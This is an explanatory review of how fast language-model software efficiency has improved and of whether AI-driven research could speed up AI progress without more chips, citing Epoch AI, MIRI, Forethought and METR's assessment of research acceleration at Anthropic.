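Two other estimates use test results from recent models, and so include at least some of the gains from training after pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 tests into one score for each model. They assumed that the score S rises with training compute C in the same way for every model:

S = k × ln C + b

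The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the software. The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models, in which Meta used one recipe at several sizes. This largely avoids Whitfill's objection, because the methods stay the same within a family while compute changes. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so better software cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

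The value of k differs between model families. The saving is 4-fold a year with the value from Llama 2 and 20-fold with the value from Llama 3.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues also had to assume that k stays constant over time, which they had too little data to test. The assumption fails if newer methods make extra compute more valuable, as the transformer seems to have done.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls after a model first reaches it. For models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates that the compute fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and 60-fold by another. After weighing other studies, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

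In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers were widely thought to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When an inefficient model is the first to reach some level of capability, the next model to reach it will seem like a bigger advance in efficiency than it is. The high figures may well measure how quickly rivals can catch up with a leader, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly the best methods improve.

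Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting the whole of training. He cautions that this guess could easily change. One of his simpler checks suggests a lower figure of 2- to 5-fold a year. It compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, which took about as much training compute but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

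The hardware side is much less uncertain. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Computing performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth in compute comes from higher spending and the rest from better chips.

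The next table combines each software estimate with the same fivefold growth in compute. The studies cover different years and different stages of training, so the shares are only a rough guide.

| Estimate | Yearly gain from software | Software's share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han (small models) | 1.57 | 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues (reconstruction) | 2.1 | 32% |
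| Ho and colleagues (pretraining) | 3 | 41% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (combined tests) | 6 | 53% |
| Epoch AI (best guess) | 10 (2 to 50) | 59% (30% to 71%) |
| MIRI (expected catch-up) | 20 (2 to 200) | 65% (30% to 77%) |

The two lowest figures come from controlled experiments, which cover only what the experimenters tested. The higher ones come from comparing finished models, whose quality reflects everything their makers did. Much of the quality of recent models comes from training after pretraining, so the true rate for them is probably above the experimental figures.

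### What the software consisted of

A small project by Andrej Karpathy allows a more concrete breakdown. His program nanochat trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. By his estimate, GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, so the price fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests how the factor might divide:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
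|---|---|---|
| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning methods | 5 | 25% |
| Programs that use the chips more fully | 2.5 | 14% |

This is a guess, and Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models. But like Patel and Han, he puts data ahead of model design.

The last row is hard to classify as either hardware or software. Suppose a company's programs use 60% of its chips' capacity. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. Anyone who counts their work as a 1.5-fold software gain, and all the new chips as a hardware gain, counts the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that this double counting inflates Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess that algorithms improve about fourfold a year. The gains from such work are also limited, since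 no program can use more than 100% of a chip's capacity.

Some of the savings attributed to data also depend on hardware. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from and used only 3% of the compute. But the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

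Software progress in language models has come mostly from one new design (the transformer), better text and training in reasoning. Steady, small refinements contributed much less. The three main advances depend on hardware to different degrees. With 2017's computers, switching to transformers would have reduced the computing a laboratory needed by a factor of about 77, compared with several hundred by 2023. Better text would have helped the laboratory almost at once, since Patel and Han found their 12-fold saving with only 10¹⁹ FLOP.

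## Whether AI research could speed up without more chips

AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI. This could create a feedback loop, in which better software makes AI better at research, which then produces still better software. If the loop is strong enough, AI could improve very quickly on the chips that already exist. Economists and forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

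*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes such a speedup. Two of its authors expected AI to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 5 and eventually by 1,000, according to Web Directions' *AI 2027*, a summary of a podcast with them. Skeptics answer that AI research depends on experiments. Testing an idea about training requires training a model, and those tests have been getting larger. If the skeptics are right, a million AIs doing research would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

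### When the loop grows and when it fades

Most models of the loop start from an equation that economists use for research in general:

rate of improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of the software, R is the research effort, and δ is a constant. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as software improves. If researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, λ is below 1. The ratio λ/β, usually written r, is the return to software research. Each time the total amount of research to date doubles, efficiency doubles roughly r times.

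Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, without duplicated work. Each time software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much work as the last one, so twice as many researchers finish it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work, and twice as many researchers need twice as long. Starting from a first doubling that takes 12 months:

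| Return to research (r) | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

If r is 2, any number of doublings would fit into three and a half years, although real software would reach some limit first. If r is 0.5, the fifth doubling alone would take 16 years.

To estimate r from past progress, researchers divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that both grew about threefold a year, which puts r at 1, on the dividing line. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives 1.07, because staff numbers had grown about 2.4-fold a year and efficiency about 2.5-fold. At 1.07, each doubling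 would take only 4% less time than the one before, so an explosion would look much like ordinary progress for years.

These results depend on the rate of software progress, which is still disputed for language models. If research effort grows threefold a year, the 1.57-fold yearly gain that Patel and Han measured in small models makes r about 0.4, while Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold makes it 2.1. Estimates from other fields are also inconclusive. Tadepalli lists published estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Only the language model estimate has an uncertainty range entirely above 1, starting at 1.07.

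In practice AI can do only some research tasks, so Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability. If only efficiency improves, the same chips can run more AI researchers, but the tasks that still need humans limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can take over more tasks, but a fixed amount of AI labor is spread across them. An explosion therefore requires both to improve fast enough, which in his model means a return above 1 for each. Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and his model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

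### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If AI gave a laboratory ten times as many researchers but no more chips, they might design their experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and abandon hopeless ones early. Researchers and compute would then be substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) above 1. But if every serious idea still needed a large test, σ would be below 1 and most of the new researchers would add little.

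Whitfill and Wu found that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, ideas would have to become easier to find as software improves. They consider the second condition fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily companies can replace people with compute, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages rose while compute became much cheaper, so a company that could easily replace people with compute should have bought far more compute per employee, and these companies did. Each 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with about 2.6% more compute per employee, so their first estimate of σ was 2.58.

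Their second estimate, close to zero, measures compute by the number of near-full-size experiments it could run. If a company's largest training run and its research compute both grow tenfold, it can run no more of these experiments than before. Each FLOP became cheaper, but the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute instead of replacing experiments with staff, as we would expect if they needed both. The two estimates therefore rest on different assumptions about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, and the spending records can't show which is right.

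The records are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, which keeps the number of near-full-size experiments constant. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. This error would change σ only if the true ratio changed over the years. The first estimate also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the dividing line.

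### How much compute past ideas needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the original papers to estimate how much compute went into the experiments behind 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the improvements could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. For example, the experiments in the 2017 transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which eight H100s at full efficiency could do in under an hour and a half.

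A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation to develop. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a whole model to check that they worked. Some of these did need many chips for short tests.

This is good evidence that important ideas can come from small experiments, but Barnett counted only the experiments in each paper. His totals leave out failed attempts, the earlier research behind each idea, and most of the later work to confirm that it worked in large models. Compute requirements also grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the improvements that needed almost no computation. If that continues, a typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, or 25,000 times as much as the transformer paper used.

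The rise may mean that researchers have used up the ideas that take little computing to test. They may also just be using the larger computers they now have. Barnett expects that a shortage would make them run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so they probably need less computing than they have used in the past.

### Software that needs bigger computers

An idea that is cheap to discover may still need a large computer to be useful, as the transformer partly did. Cunningham and colleagues show with an extreme example how this could stop the loop. The usual model makes capability equal to A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. In their alternative it is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, so software better than the compute can use adds nothing. Suppose both start at 100:

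| | Start | Software × 100 | Software × 100 and compute × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Scale-dependent model | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the scale-dependent model, AI researchers could make software a hundred times better and see no benefit until somebody bought more chips.

However, past improvements may have favored large computers because laboratories expected to own larger ones. They had little reason to look for methods that helped only small training runs. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for different methods, and Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress might still be possible that way. Karpathy's digit reader suggests that such methods exist, but also that laboratories might run out of them, as he ran out of easy improvements.

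### Whether data would run out first

Companies have also relied on better training data, much of it from human experts. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, argues that a shortage of such data would slow the loop but not stop it. Forethought doesn't expect the amount of data to be a serious problem, because software progress includes learning the same skills from less data, and researchers can reuse the same text in many experiments.

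Data quality is a harder problem. Developers have improved their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from existing software. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce superior examples itself, for instance by thinking about each one for a long time, and that takes compute. AI might also be worse at working with its own inventions than with human ones. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written many tutorials about it and programs that use it, and a new design would start with no such material.

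Forethought expects these problems to make every step harder by about the same proportion. If each doubling takes 50% longer, successive doublings at an r of 2 take 18, 12.7 and 9 months instead of 12, 8.5 and 6, so progress still accelerates. But the argument depends on the delay staying proportional. If good data becomes harder to produce with every step beyond human ability, r falls. Past estimates of r may also be too high for that stage, because they include gains from data humans had already made.

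Forethought takes more seriously the possibility that software progress depends on growing training compute. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, r is half its estimated value, which Forethought says "could very plausibly block" an explosion. Halving would reduce even the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.95.

### How the 2025 forecasts look so far

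In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published forecasts of whether effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. A few months earlier, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that artificial general intelligence was about 30 years away.

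The best evidence on how much AI has sped up research since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

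*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of it. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's own public estimate of the speedup, made in August, was slightly lower than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

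The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz puts the measured pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although that scenario overestimated measurable progress in 2025. The threefold acceleration in METR's 2025 survey has not happened, but a company moving at 1.9 times its old pace is nearly halfway from no speedup to a threefold one.

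None of this shows what would happen without more chips, because training compute kept growing, even if its growth didn't speed up. AI researchers need chips too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that, over the summer, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000.

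Measures of work have also risen more than measures of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that each engineer contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that staff thought AI had made them four times as productive. Models improved only twice as fast. This gap could arise because experiments hold researchers back, or because lines of code and staff's estimates of their own productivity exaggerate what AI contributes.

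Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure to judge whether the loop could already sustain itself. By their estimates, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those points also double research output, which requires a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was only 9% per point, so doubling efficiency raised research output by about half. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate was too high, so the true gain was probably smaller. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain per point to be rising.

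### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer estimate

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel doubted the intelligence explosion when he hosted an interview about *AI 2027* in 2025. Earlier in 2026, he would still have put superintelligence most of a decade away. But in his essay of November 13, 2026, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

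AI's progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In about three years, AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel accepts that AI has been better at solving well-defined problems than at inventing new theories, but he thinks this matters less in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand things. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas that were already known, and AI is very good at finding such combinations.

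One weakness of the comparison is that answers in AI research can be harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, but to find out whether a new training method works in a large model, a company may have to train one. If tests on small models predict results in large ones well, AI research is enough like mathematics for Patel's argument to hold. Otherwise, AI could propose thousands of good ideas, but the company would have enough chips to test only a few.

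Erdil's estimate has also moved earlier since 2025, but it is still later than Patel's. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on November 27, is a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, so his forecast will be tested first.

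### The observation that would separate the two sides

Both sides expect AI to keep improving while companies keep buying chips, so further rises in test scores won't settle the dispute. A better test would hold compute for training and experiments constant, add a large amount of AI labor, and track how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. If each halving took less time than the one before, AI would be speeding up its own development without more chips. If a burst of improvements gave way to slower progress, the limit would be compute for experiments or a shortage of easy ideas.

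In a small related test, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and counted the cost of both the agents and their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This favors the skeptics, though the test covers only one task and the agents of mid-2026, and the curve of the agents' progress against spending comes from a single run.

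A company could run a full-scale experiment by giving extra researchers to some randomly chosen teams and extra compute to others. Cunningham and colleagues recommend this but admit that it would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Companies could also publish how much compute their newest models need to reach a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli calculated that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than all the other inputs combined. METR, which has seen some of the relevant data, found no clear bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible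 bottlenecks.
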